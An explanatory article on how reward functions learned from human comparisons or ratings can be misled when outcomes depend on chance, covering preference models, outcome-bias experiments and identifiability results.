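# Learning reward functions from human feedback when outcomes depend on luck

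## How a reward function is learned from human judgements, and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number attached to each step of the system's behaviour. In the classical setting, a designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number. Good reward functions are hard to write. For example, a household robot should be quick and careful and keep out of people's way, and a formula for that mixture is likely to leave something out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge samples of the behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their judgements. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern form of RLHF to two groups who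 independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011.

The method can go wrong when results depend partly on luck. A person who sees a reckless decision turn out well may approve of it, and the algorithm may then raise its estimate of the reward for recklessness. Whether that happens depends on what people attend to when they judge and how the algorithm interprets their judgements.

### States, actions and values

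Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a in a state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and yields a reward r(s, a, s′). A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call a task deterministic if every action in every state leads to exactly one next state, and stochastic if at least one action has several possible next states. In one stochastic example, a vehicle crosses a grid, losing 1 per move, gaining 1 per coin and gaining 50 at the goal. If it enters a tunnel, it comes out of another one picked at random. One of the exits has a sheep, and a vehicle that comes out there loses 50 and its trip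 ends. Two vehicles can therefore make the same good decision to enter a tunnel and receive very different rewards.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of rewards until the task ends. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the formulas here leave out.) Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns, so the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of all possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

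The state value V*(s) is the expected return from state s if every later decision is the best available. The action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) ]

Here E stands for the average over the possible next states. V*(s) equals the largest Q*(s, a) on offer, since optimal behaviour begins with the best action. The difference between the two is the optimal advantage:

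A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage of an action is zero if the action is a best one and negative otherwise. Its size is the expected reward lost by choosing that action instead of a best one.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a gamble in which winning and losing are equally likely. In this adaptation, a safe action always yields 0, while a risky action gains 5 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Nothing happens afterwards, so every end state has value 0. The risky action's value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = 3 − 4 = −1, and the safe action's value is 0. The starting state is therefore worth 0, and the risky action has an advantage of −1. The risky action is the wrong choice even though it wins more often than it loses.

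### From comparisons to a reward function

In RLHF, the reward function r is learned rather than written by hand. A trainer, who is a person or, in simulations, a program standing in for one, looks at segments, which are short sequences of states and actions without rewards.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) adapted the procedure to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward estimate, r̂. Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning improves it against the current r̂. In the second, software picks pairs of segments from the resulting behaviour and shows them to the trainer as clips of one to two seconds. The trainer can choose either clip, call them equally good or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded.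 The third process refits r̂ to all the answers so far. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

The database stores each answer as two segments, σ₁ and σ₂, with a pair of numbers μ = (μ₁, μ₂). The pair is (1, 0) if the trainer preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. To connect these answers with a reward function, the algorithm needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a trainer prefers one segment to another. The usual formula gives each segment a score f, calculated from a candidate reward function, and passes the difference in scores through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

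P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(σ₁) − f(σ₂)]))

Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The formula describes a trainer who usually picks the higher-scoring segment but is less consistent when the scores are close. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts who will win.

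Fitting then means choosing r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all stored pairs:

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ]

Suppose the current r̂ scores the first segment 1 higher than the second. The pair then adds about 0.31 to the loss if the trainer preferred the first segment, and about 1.31 if the trainer preferred the second. Reducing the total loss moves r̂ towards a reward function under which the trainer's answers were likely.

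The loss does not specify the score f. Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, which is the sum of rewards within the segment, and most later work followed them. Knox and colleagues keep the loss and the logistic function but use regret as the score, which is the expected reward lost through the segment's decisions. The effect of a lucky win on r̂ depends largely on which score is used.

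Ratings are the other common form of feedback. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the trainer sees one segment at a time and puts it in a class, for instance one of five from "very bad" to "very good". The algorithm sums the predicted rewards over each segment and rescales the sums to lie between 0 and 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many segments as the trainer put there, and fits r̂ with a cross-entropy loss over the classes. With ratings, the trainer can say that two clips are both bad, which a comparison does not allow. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) treats the classes as an ordered scale and proves guarantees that earlier rating methods lacked. Whether rating or comparing, the trainer reacts to behaviour that has run once, with whatever luck it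 happened to have.

### Label noise and outcome noise

Label noise is randomness or error in the trainer's answer. For example, a distracted annotator may mean to choose the left clip but click on the right one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models such errors as flips of the intended answer, with a probability that varies from pair to pair. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder correction, assuming a 10% chance that the trainer answers at random, because people make occasional mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts disagreement between annotators as label noise.

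Outcome noise is chance in what follows from an action. A system might take the same risky action twice from the same start, with one clip showing a gain of 5 and the other a loss of 10. An attentive trainer who makes no mistake prefers the first clip, yet the database now holds a preference between two identical decisions. The trainer would probably give the same answer if shown the same clips again, whereas taking the same action again might produce a different clip. Better-rested annotators, clearer instructions or a model of flipped labels would all reduce label noise, but they would not change this preference.

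In real data it can be hard to tell why an answer disagrees with the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the task's built-in reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets from Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks. The paper counts all of these contradictions as label noise, but a trainer choosing at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the samples were small, the higher rates suggest that people were judging by some standard other than the built-in reward. The rates alone cannot show which contradictions came from a different standard and which were careless mistakes.

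### Splitting a result into decision and luck

A short piece of algebra separates the quality of a decision from the luck of its result. Over a single step, the outcome is worth the reward received plus the value of the state reached. Subtracting the value of the state before the action gives the gain or loss that an observer sees. Adding and subtracting Q*(s, a) splits that figure in two:

r + V*(s′) − V*(s) = [ Q*(s, a) − V*(s) ] + [ r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a) ]

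The first bracket is the optimal advantage. It depends on the state and the action alone, so it is the same however things turn out. The second bracket is the luck term, the amount by which the result beat or fell short of the action's own average. Knox and colleagues isolate the same expression as the effect of random transitions on expected return. For the gamble the pieces are:

| Action and result | Probability | Observed gain or loss | Optimal advantage | Luck term |
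|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, wins | 0.6 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Risky, loses | 0.4 | −10 | −1 | −9 |

The luck term averages zero for any action because it subtracts Q*(s, a) from r + V*(s′), and Q*(s, a) is by definition the average of r + V*(s′) over the possible next states. In the gamble, 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−9) = 3.6 − 3.6 = 0. Reinforcement learning has long used this result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that reward plus next value minus current value is an unbiased estimate of an action's advantage if the value function is correct. If it is wrong, the estimate can be biased.

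Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, extend the split to the return of a whole run. They imagine a second player, nature, that picks each next state, and they show that the return equals the value of the starting state plus the contributions of the system's actions (skill) and of nature's (luck). In their lottery example, two people choose numbers with the same expected reward, but one wins a million dollars. Their luck term is slightly narrower than the one above because their reward depends only on the state and action, so luck enters only through the value of the next state. They also measure value under any policy of interest, which need not be optimal.

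Over a segment of several steps the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the identity becomes:

partial return + V*(end state) − V*(start state) = −regret + sum of the luck terms

The left-hand side is called the change in expected return. In a deterministic task every luck term is zero, so the change in expected return equals negated regret, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out. The two differ only when transitions are random. In a deterministic task, both scores therefore rank every pair of segments alike, so an experiment cannot show whether trainers were scoring decisions by regret or results by change in expected return.

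When outcomes depend on chance, a single result is a poor guide to the decision behind it. The risky action is worse than the safe one by 1 on average, but its results have a standard deviation of about 7.3. Someone who sees each action once and judges by the result will favour the gamble 60% of the time. Someone who averages the results of a hundred gambles will find that average ahead of the safe action only about 9% of the time. Collecting more one-off comparisons leaves the share in favour of the gamble near 60%, because each comparison records only which result was better, not by how much.

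Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated a similar failure without human feedback. They studied methods that learn from recorded runs which action tends to precede a desired return. In their test task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with negative expected returns. One gamble averages −2.5 but sometimes gives 1, and it accounts for a third of the recorded runs that returned exactly 1. A system that imitates those runs gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They fixed this by grouping runs in a way that carries no information about chance events, and learning from each group's average return. This method reached the full 1.0 in their experiment, compared with −0.02 for the ordinary method.

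Paster and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks hide the problem, because Atari games and the simulated walking tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine are deterministic or nearly so. Christiano and colleagues also ran their experiments on Atari games and MuJoCo robots, so their success with human comparisons came from tasks where luck was unlikely to mislead anyone.

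## Why people credit decisions for lucky results

People tend to let a result affect their opinion of the decision behind it, even when chance affected the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, call this outcome bias only when the judge already has all the relevant information, so the result adds nothing. Otherwise, judging a decision partly by its result is often reasonable, because the result may hint at something the decision-maker knew and the judge did not. They distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely that result was beforehand. To keep hindsight bias out of their experiments, they told participants the odds.

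### Medical decisions and money gambles

In the first of their five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) through 0 (both decisions equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded students to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it.

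The students gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest. The study probably understates the effect because each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

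The third experiment used money gambles, which are closer to the choice between a safe and a risky action. Forty students rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30, understanding that a fair roulette wheel decided every result. In one case, a man turned down a certain $100 for a 50% chance of $200, which has the same expected value. The students rated his decision 3.0 when he won and −8.9 when he lost. Over four such pairs, winning raised the rating by 9.9 points.

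People also judged decisions by what the rejected option would have produced. They rated a man's decision to take a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Comparisons in reward learning may have a similar effect, because a trainer who sees a safe action beside a winning gamble also sees that the gamble earned more.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. One was unsure and seven said no, but all seven still showed the bias, including four who believed they had ignored the outcome. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey counted decision ratings only from students who wrote that outcomes should not matter. These students still rated decisions 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale when the outcome was good. Students also expected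 physicians whose patients did well to be more competent in the future, although they knew that other staff had carried out the procedures. One participant who thought outcomes should count explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined a partner choosing between two decks of cards, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. But switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win, because the first card was evidence about the unknown deck's mix. The students could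 have judged the partner on that basis, but their answers mostly went against it.

### Replications

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating, and everyone had to answer four factual questions correctly before continuing. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are larger than in 1988, although Aiyer and colleagues caution against comparing effect sizes between the two designs.

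Unlike the 1988 students, most of their participants said that outcomes should count. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant outcomes definitely should count, and only 44 participants said they should not. Some may have thought the question was about whether a physician should weigh the possible outcomes before deciding. If they understood it as intended, most were applying a standard they accepted when they judged decisions partly by their outcomes. The 44 who rejected that standard still gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

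In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put the same case to 2,058 people in the United States. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. About four weeks later, the same people read the same versions again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The two versions also differed in the stated risk of death, 8% in the successful case and 2% in the failed one, so the physician whose patient died received the lower rating despite choosing the safer operation. The gap would probably have been wider if the risks had been equal.

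Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each participant, guided by that person's other survey answers. These "digital twins" all approved of the operation, with no significant difference between when it succeeded and when it failed. This suggests that simulated trainers of this kind could miss a bias that human trainers have. The researchers say the model's answers may reflect more trust in doctors than people have, so the same lack of bias might not appear with other gambles.

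### Rewarding and punishing accidents

Rating a written case does not affect the physician, whereas a trainer's answers change what the system does next. Economic games in which one player rewards or punishes another are closer to the trainer's position. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. The selfish die had four faces that gave the roller everything, one that split the money evenly and one that gave it all to the other player. The second die made an even split most likely, and the third favoured the other player. The choice of die showed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results.

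The other player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the roller's payoff, at no cost to themselves. This player committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters applied the response in only one game in ten, so that rollers had little reason to choose a die that favored the other player just to avoid a penalty.

Of the 30 responders, 11 reacted only to the result, 14 to both the result and the die, and none to the die alone. The other five awarded $9 whatever happened. On average, a selfish result cost the roller $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die cost $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Confusion about the dice is unlikely to explain this pattern, because 28 of the 30 correctly used the most probable result to explain which die they expected the roller to choose. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette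 (2009) that he would tend to reward a stingy choice that accidentally paid him, and might punish a generous one that did not.

Some of this reaction was not a judgment of the roller's choice. In a control condition with another 30 pairs, the roller had to use a single die on which all three results were equally likely. Responders still took away $2.17 more after a selfish result than after an even split, and gave $2.53 more after a generous one, presumably to even out the money. Giving the roller a choice of dice increased the penalty for a selfish result by about $2.12 but added nothing to the reward for a generous one. The game is therefore better evidence that people blame others for bad luck than that they praise them for good luck. A trainer usually has no money at stake in a clip, and so has nothing to even out. If such a trainer punished bad luck but did not reward good luck, the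 system could learn to avoid gambles worth taking.

Whether people react to the decision or the result also depends on how they can respond. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, ran a version in which a player split $4 by choosing one of two dice, one likely to give a selfish split and the other a fair one. In one group of 31 responders, who could add or subtract money, 14 reacted to the choice of die and 14 to the result. In another group of 31, who decided whether to keep the same partner for the next round, 24 reacted to the choice of die and 8 to the result.

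Martin and Cushman suggest that people punish accidents because punishment teaches, and even an accident is a chance to tell someone to behave differently. Choosing a partner requires predicting how that person will behave, and intentions are a better guide to this than results. They admit that the impulse to teach is misplaced in their game, since a roller who picked the fair die has nothing to learn. A trainer in reward learning is also teaching, and so may be more tempted to judge by results, though wording the question differently might reduce the temptation. Asking people to choose a partner doesn't always prevent them from crediting luck, since students in the card experiment preferred lucky partners. But the partner there shared every win and loss, so the choice of deck gave no sign of good or bad intentions.

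### Four reasons for the same answer

A trainer who compares a clip of the safe action, worth 0, with a clip in which the risky action gains 5 might pick the risky one for at least four reasons.

The first reason is outcome bias. The trainer knows that the gamble loses 1 on average and would have advised against it, but the win makes the decision look better.

The trainer may instead be making a sensible inference about unknown odds. The gamble is worth taking if it wins more than two times in three. Suppose the trainer sees a 70% chance that it wins 60% of the time, which makes it worth −1, and a 30% chance that it wins 80% of the time, which makes it worth 2. Its expected value is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, and the trainer would turn it down. After seeing one win, the trainer should raise the probability of the better odds to

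(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36

The expected value rises to about 0.09, so the trainer now favours the gamble. The trainer's reasoning is correct even though the true odds are 60%, and further clips would gradually correct the estimate.

A result can also be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey argue that judging by outcomes makes sense when the decision-maker has much more information than the judge, or has a motive to mislead the judge about it. Without other information, they consider it reasonable to suspect that a bad decision led to a space-shuttle accident. They also warn that people may give outcomes too much weight even where outcomes are relevant. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) returns to the question of when such judgments are justified. The case for judging by outcomes has some force in reward learning, because a trainer who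 watches a clip of a second or two may know far less about the odds than the policy has learned from thousands of trials. It has little force early in training, when the policy acts almost at random and a win is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

Another possible reason is that the trainer has a real taste for risk. The values of 5 and −10 come from the designer's reward function, and the trainer may not share them. If the trainer counts a loss as only −7, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−7) = 0.2, and choosing it is right by the trainer's own standard.

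Finally, a trainer asked "Which clip is better?" could easily take it to mean "Which clip ended better?" and choose the clip that gained 5. People also often call a decision bad when they mean that it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey worried about this ambiguity, so they asked participants whether outcomes should count.

These reasons lead to different answers in other situations. The table shows what a trainer with only one of them would do.

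| Reason for choosing the winning gamble | Would also choose a losing gamble over the safe action | Would still choose the winning gamble after learning the odds | Would still choose it after learning the odds and hearing that the question is about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inference about unknown odds | No | No | No |
| Taste for risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
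| Question about results | No | Yes | No |

Baron and Hershey could isolate outcome bias because they stated the odds, asked about the quality of the thinking, and collected ratings of the same choice after good and bad results. A taste for risk would raise both ratings equally, so it cannot explain the gap. Baron and Hershey's main remaining worry was that some participants might not have believed what they read about the decision-maker's information.

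A single label allows none of these checks, and it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the trainer's reason. Asking more people about the same two clips does not help, because all four reasons lead to the same choice. Even a large dataset can be ambiguous if the analyst does not separate wins from losses. If 60% of labels favour the gamble, every trainer may be judging by results, or they may all be judging the decision, with 60% of them liking risk.

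What the system should learn depends on which reason is correct. If the trainers like risk, it should learn to gamble, because that is what they want. If they were biased by the outcome or misunderstood the question, it should learn to choose the safe action. If they were guessing at the odds, their labels partly reflect their beliefs about the environment, and the system can often estimate the odds more accurately by trying the action many times.

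## The partial return model: how summed reward handles a gamble

The most common preference model takes no account of why a trainer chose a clip. It assumes that the trainer adds up the rewards in each segment and usually picks the larger sum:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)]))

The partial return of a segment σ, written Σr(σ), is the sum of the rewards at each of its steps. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a different model but describes the partial return model as the assumption behind most existing work. Summing is convenient because a neural network can estimate the reward of each step and the software only has to add the estimates. But the sum leaves out the probabilities of other outcomes and the value of the state where the segment ends.

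In the gamble from the earlier sections, the safe action yields 0, and the risky one gains 5 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Suppose each clip shows one action and its result. A trainer who follows the formula picks a winning clip over the safe one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, and a losing clip over the safe one with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.005%. Whether the system learns to gamble from these answers depends on whether its reward function can assign different rewards to a win and a loss.

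### When the reward depends only on the state and action

If r̂ depends only on the state and the action, it has to give every risky clip the same reward, whether the clip shows a win or a loss. The share of comparisons in which the trainer prefers the risky clip is

0.6 × 0.9933 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.596

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals this share, so the fitted difference is

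r̂(risky) − r̂(safe) = ln(0.596 / 0.404) ≈ 0.39

The true difference in expected reward is −1, so the fitted difference has the wrong sign, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. A trainer who never made a mistake would raise the fitted difference slightly, to ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The size of the loss has almost no effect on the fit. If the risky action lost 1,000 instead of 10, its expected reward would be −397, but the trainer would still pick it in 59.6% of comparisons and the fitted difference would still be 0.39. The fit can also undervalue an action. One that gains 10 with probability 0.4 and loses 5 with probability 0.6 has an expected reward of 1, yet the fit puts it 0.39 below the safe action.

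Knox and colleagues give buying a lottery ticket as an example of a bad decision that the partial return model can favour after a lucky outcome. That is true of a single comparison involving a winning ticket. Over many comparisons, though, nearly all tickets lose, so a reward that depends only on the action would rank buying a ticket below not buying one. Gambles that usually bring a small gain and occasionally a large loss, such as driving slightly too fast, are more dangerous for this kind of fit.

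In the simulated-robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues, r̂ depended on the current observation and action, and in their Atari experiments it depended on the last four observations. If the clip continues after the gamble and the next observation shows a win, r̂ can still assign the reward to the winning state, one step late. The error remains if the clip ends before the result is visible, or if the trainer can see something about the result that r̂'s input lacks.

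Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse this problem in general terms. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotator's answer but is missing from the reward function's input. It may be the annotator's identity, or a detail that the annotator can see and the system cannot, which would include the result of a gamble. They prove that if the data cover all pairs of options equally, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

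With two actions, the Borda count amounts to a majority vote, which the gamble wins by 60 to 40. With three, the ranking of any two can depend on the third. In the table, the third action always loses 5, and the trainer always picks the better result.

| Action | Expected reward | Wins against safe | Wins against risky | Wins against sure loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
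| Risky | −1 | 0.6 | | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sure loss of 5 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | | 0.2 |

The safe action now ranks first, which happens to be correct. But if the third action always gained 3 instead, the safe action's average would fall to 0.2 while the risky action's stayed at 0.6. The fitted reward would again rank the risky action above the safe one, even though neither had changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Every option's expected utility therefore equalled its number, and option 1 was the best. The learned utilities were too cautious about risk in this case because they followed the Borda count instead of expected utility. The Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4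 and puts the options just below 0.8 first.

They also prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if the luck attached to each option is independent, has the same distribution for every option and is not too unusual in form. Luck is therefore most likely to mislead the fit when some options are riskier than others. Another theorem shows that no algorithm can always recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, because different expected utilities can produce the same labels. If losing the gamble gave a reward of −4 instead of −10, the risky action would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 and would be the right choice, but a trainer who made no mistakes would still prefer it in 60% of comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related limit when the hidden factor is who is answering. Pairwise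 comparisons cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators, so rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of utilities to each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that something outside the input affected the answers, and in the synthetic test the method correctly marked the options from 0.8 upwards. However, the system can't decide whether to gamble from the width alone. One version of the method fits a normal distribution to each option, and a normal distribution that exceeds zero 60% of the time has a mean above zero, so the gamble still looks better than safety on average. To avoid risk, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest choosing by a low percentile of the distribution. That would reject the gamble, but it would also reject the version of the gamble worth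 1.4, because both versions have the same labels.

### When the reward also depends on the result

If r̂ also depends on the state reached, it can give a win and a loss different rewards. With unlimited comparisons from a trainer who follows the logistic formula exactly, the fitted reward for winning is 5 above the reward for the safe action, and the reward for losing is 10 below it. Reinforcement learning then accounts for the probabilities, because the policy tries the risky action many times and receives an average reward 1 below that of the safe action. It therefore learns to choose the safe action, even though the trainer preferred the gamble's outcome in 60% of comparisons.

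The partial return model can therefore cope with luck if it recovers the right sizes for the rewards. Knox and colleagues tested the model in simulated tasks with random transitions, and also proved that it may not recover them. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences generated by it, covering every pair of segments of a given length, determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They show in Theorem 3.2 that the partial return model is not identifiable in some tasks if the trainer always picks the segment with the larger sum.

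The first proof uses a choice between a safe action, which yields 0, and a risky one, which wins an amount w or loses 10 with equal probability. No further reward follows. The risky action's expected reward is 0.5w − 5, so it is the better choice only if w is more than 10. But for any positive w, the trainer ranks the three possible segments in the same order, with winning first, then safety, then losing.

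Suppose the true w is 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5. A reward function with w = 9 predicts every preference correctly, so it also achieves the lowest possible loss. But under that function the gamble is worth −0.5, so the system learns to choose the safe action. More data cannot help, because every comparison gives the same ranking. A trainer who judged by regret would prefer the risky action when w is 11 and the safe one when w is 9.

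Knox and colleagues explain the failure with the distinction economists draw between ordinal and cardinal utility. A utility is a number that represents how much someone values a consequence. Ordinal utilities show only the order, so 11, 0 and −10 mean the same as 9, 0 and −10, or 1, 0 and −1,000. Cardinal utilities also show the relative sizes of the gaps, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

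Ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, is enough for choosing between guaranteed outcomes, but choosing between lotteries takes cardinal utility, because expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. If we know only that someone prefers more money to less, we can't tell whether they would take this lottery over a guaranteed $170.

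The sizes of rewards also matter when they add up over time. Knox and colleagues' second proof uses a deterministic task, where error-free comparisons of single steps show that a small loss is better than a large one, but not whether two small losses are worse than one large one. Longer segments can sometimes supply the missing information. If the even-odds gamble could run twice in one segment, a win and a loss would total 1 when w is 11 and −1 when w is 9. Comparing that segment with one containing two safe actions would show which reward function was right. In the proof that uses the gamble, however, it can run only once.

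In practice, software usually fits the logistic formula even if the trainer makes no errors. Without errors, widening the gaps between rewards always makes the trainer's answers more likely under the formula, so the loss keeps falling and has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large utilities, which produces a unique solution. If the three clips appear in equal numbers of pairs, that solution places the safe clip's reward exactly halfway between the rewards for winning and losing. Any gamble with more than an even chance of winning then looks worth taking, regardless of the true amounts at stake.

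*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates the same weakness with three paths across a grid: a good one, a bad one, and one slightly worse than the bad one. Ranking the paths does not show that the last two are much closer in quality than the first two, so the paper proposes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for gaps of different sizes.

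### What a trainer's mistakes reveal

A trainer's mistakes can reveal the missing sizes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that answers with logistic errors carry more information about the reward than perfect answers. Under the logistic formula, a trainer makes fewer mistakes as the gap between two clips' summed rewards grows, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data, with many comparisons of every pair.

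The even-odds gamble shows roughly how much data this could take. Knox and colleagues do not report error rates for it, but we can calculate them from the formula. A trainer wrongly prefers safety to a win of 11 with probability 1/(1 + e¹¹), or about once in 60,000 comparisons. For a win of 9, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁹), or about once in 8,100. Rejecting w = 9 with 95% confidence would take about 24,000 comparisons of this one pair without a mistake. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for an entire task.

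Telling the two wins apart is much easier if the trainer is less certain. With all rewards divided by ten, the error rates would be 25.0% for a win of 1.1 and 28.9% for a win of 0.9, and about 500 comparisons would put them two standard errors apart. Comparing clips that are close in value also helps. If the task contains a clip worth 10, comparing a win of 11 with that clip would be more informative than comparing it with the safe clip.

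In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this problem in language models. They argue that earlier methods need exponentially more samples as the range of rewards grows, because comparisons give little information about how good a response is when it nearly always wins. Their algorithm regularly updates the policy that generates the other response in each pair, so those responses improve along with the system's own and the comparisons stay informative.

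Real mistakes may not follow the logistic formula at all, since a trainer can click on the wrong clip however large the gap is. Leaving such slips out of the model can reverse the decision that the system learns. Suppose the trainer in the running gamble follows the logistic formula but also clicks on the wrong clip once in every hundred comparisons. The trainer then prefers a win to safety 98.3% of the time and a loss to safety 1.0% of the time. If the software fits the plain formula to these comparisons with the safe action, it estimates the rewards as

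ln(0.9834 / 0.0166) ≈ 4.1 for a win, and ln(0.0100 / 0.9900) ≈ −4.6 for a loss

The gamble appears to be worth 0.6 × 4.1 − 0.4 × 4.6 ≈ 0.6, although its true value is −1. Including the correct slip rate in the model would remove this bias, but the slips would still far outnumber the rare mistakes that carry the information. With 1% slips, it would take about 3.6 million comparisons with the safe clip to separate the error rates for wins of 11 and 9 by two standard errors.

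Even unlimited answers that follow the logistic model leave another ambiguity, unrelated to chance. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy when runs vary in length. In Knox and colleagues' example, a system that loses 1 per step hurries to the goal, but if every reward rises by 2, it gains 1 per step and avoids the goal.

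### Asking about the gamble or the size of the gap

A more direct remedy is to ask the trainer about the whole gamble instead of one result. Skalse and colleagues consider a trainer who ranks lotteries over complete runs by their expected return. They prove that these preferences determine the reward function except for changes that don't affect the best policy in the same task. These include multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changing rewards for situations the system can never reach, and redistributing rewards so that every run's total shifts by the same amount. The proof relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which preferences between lotteries reveal cardinal utility.

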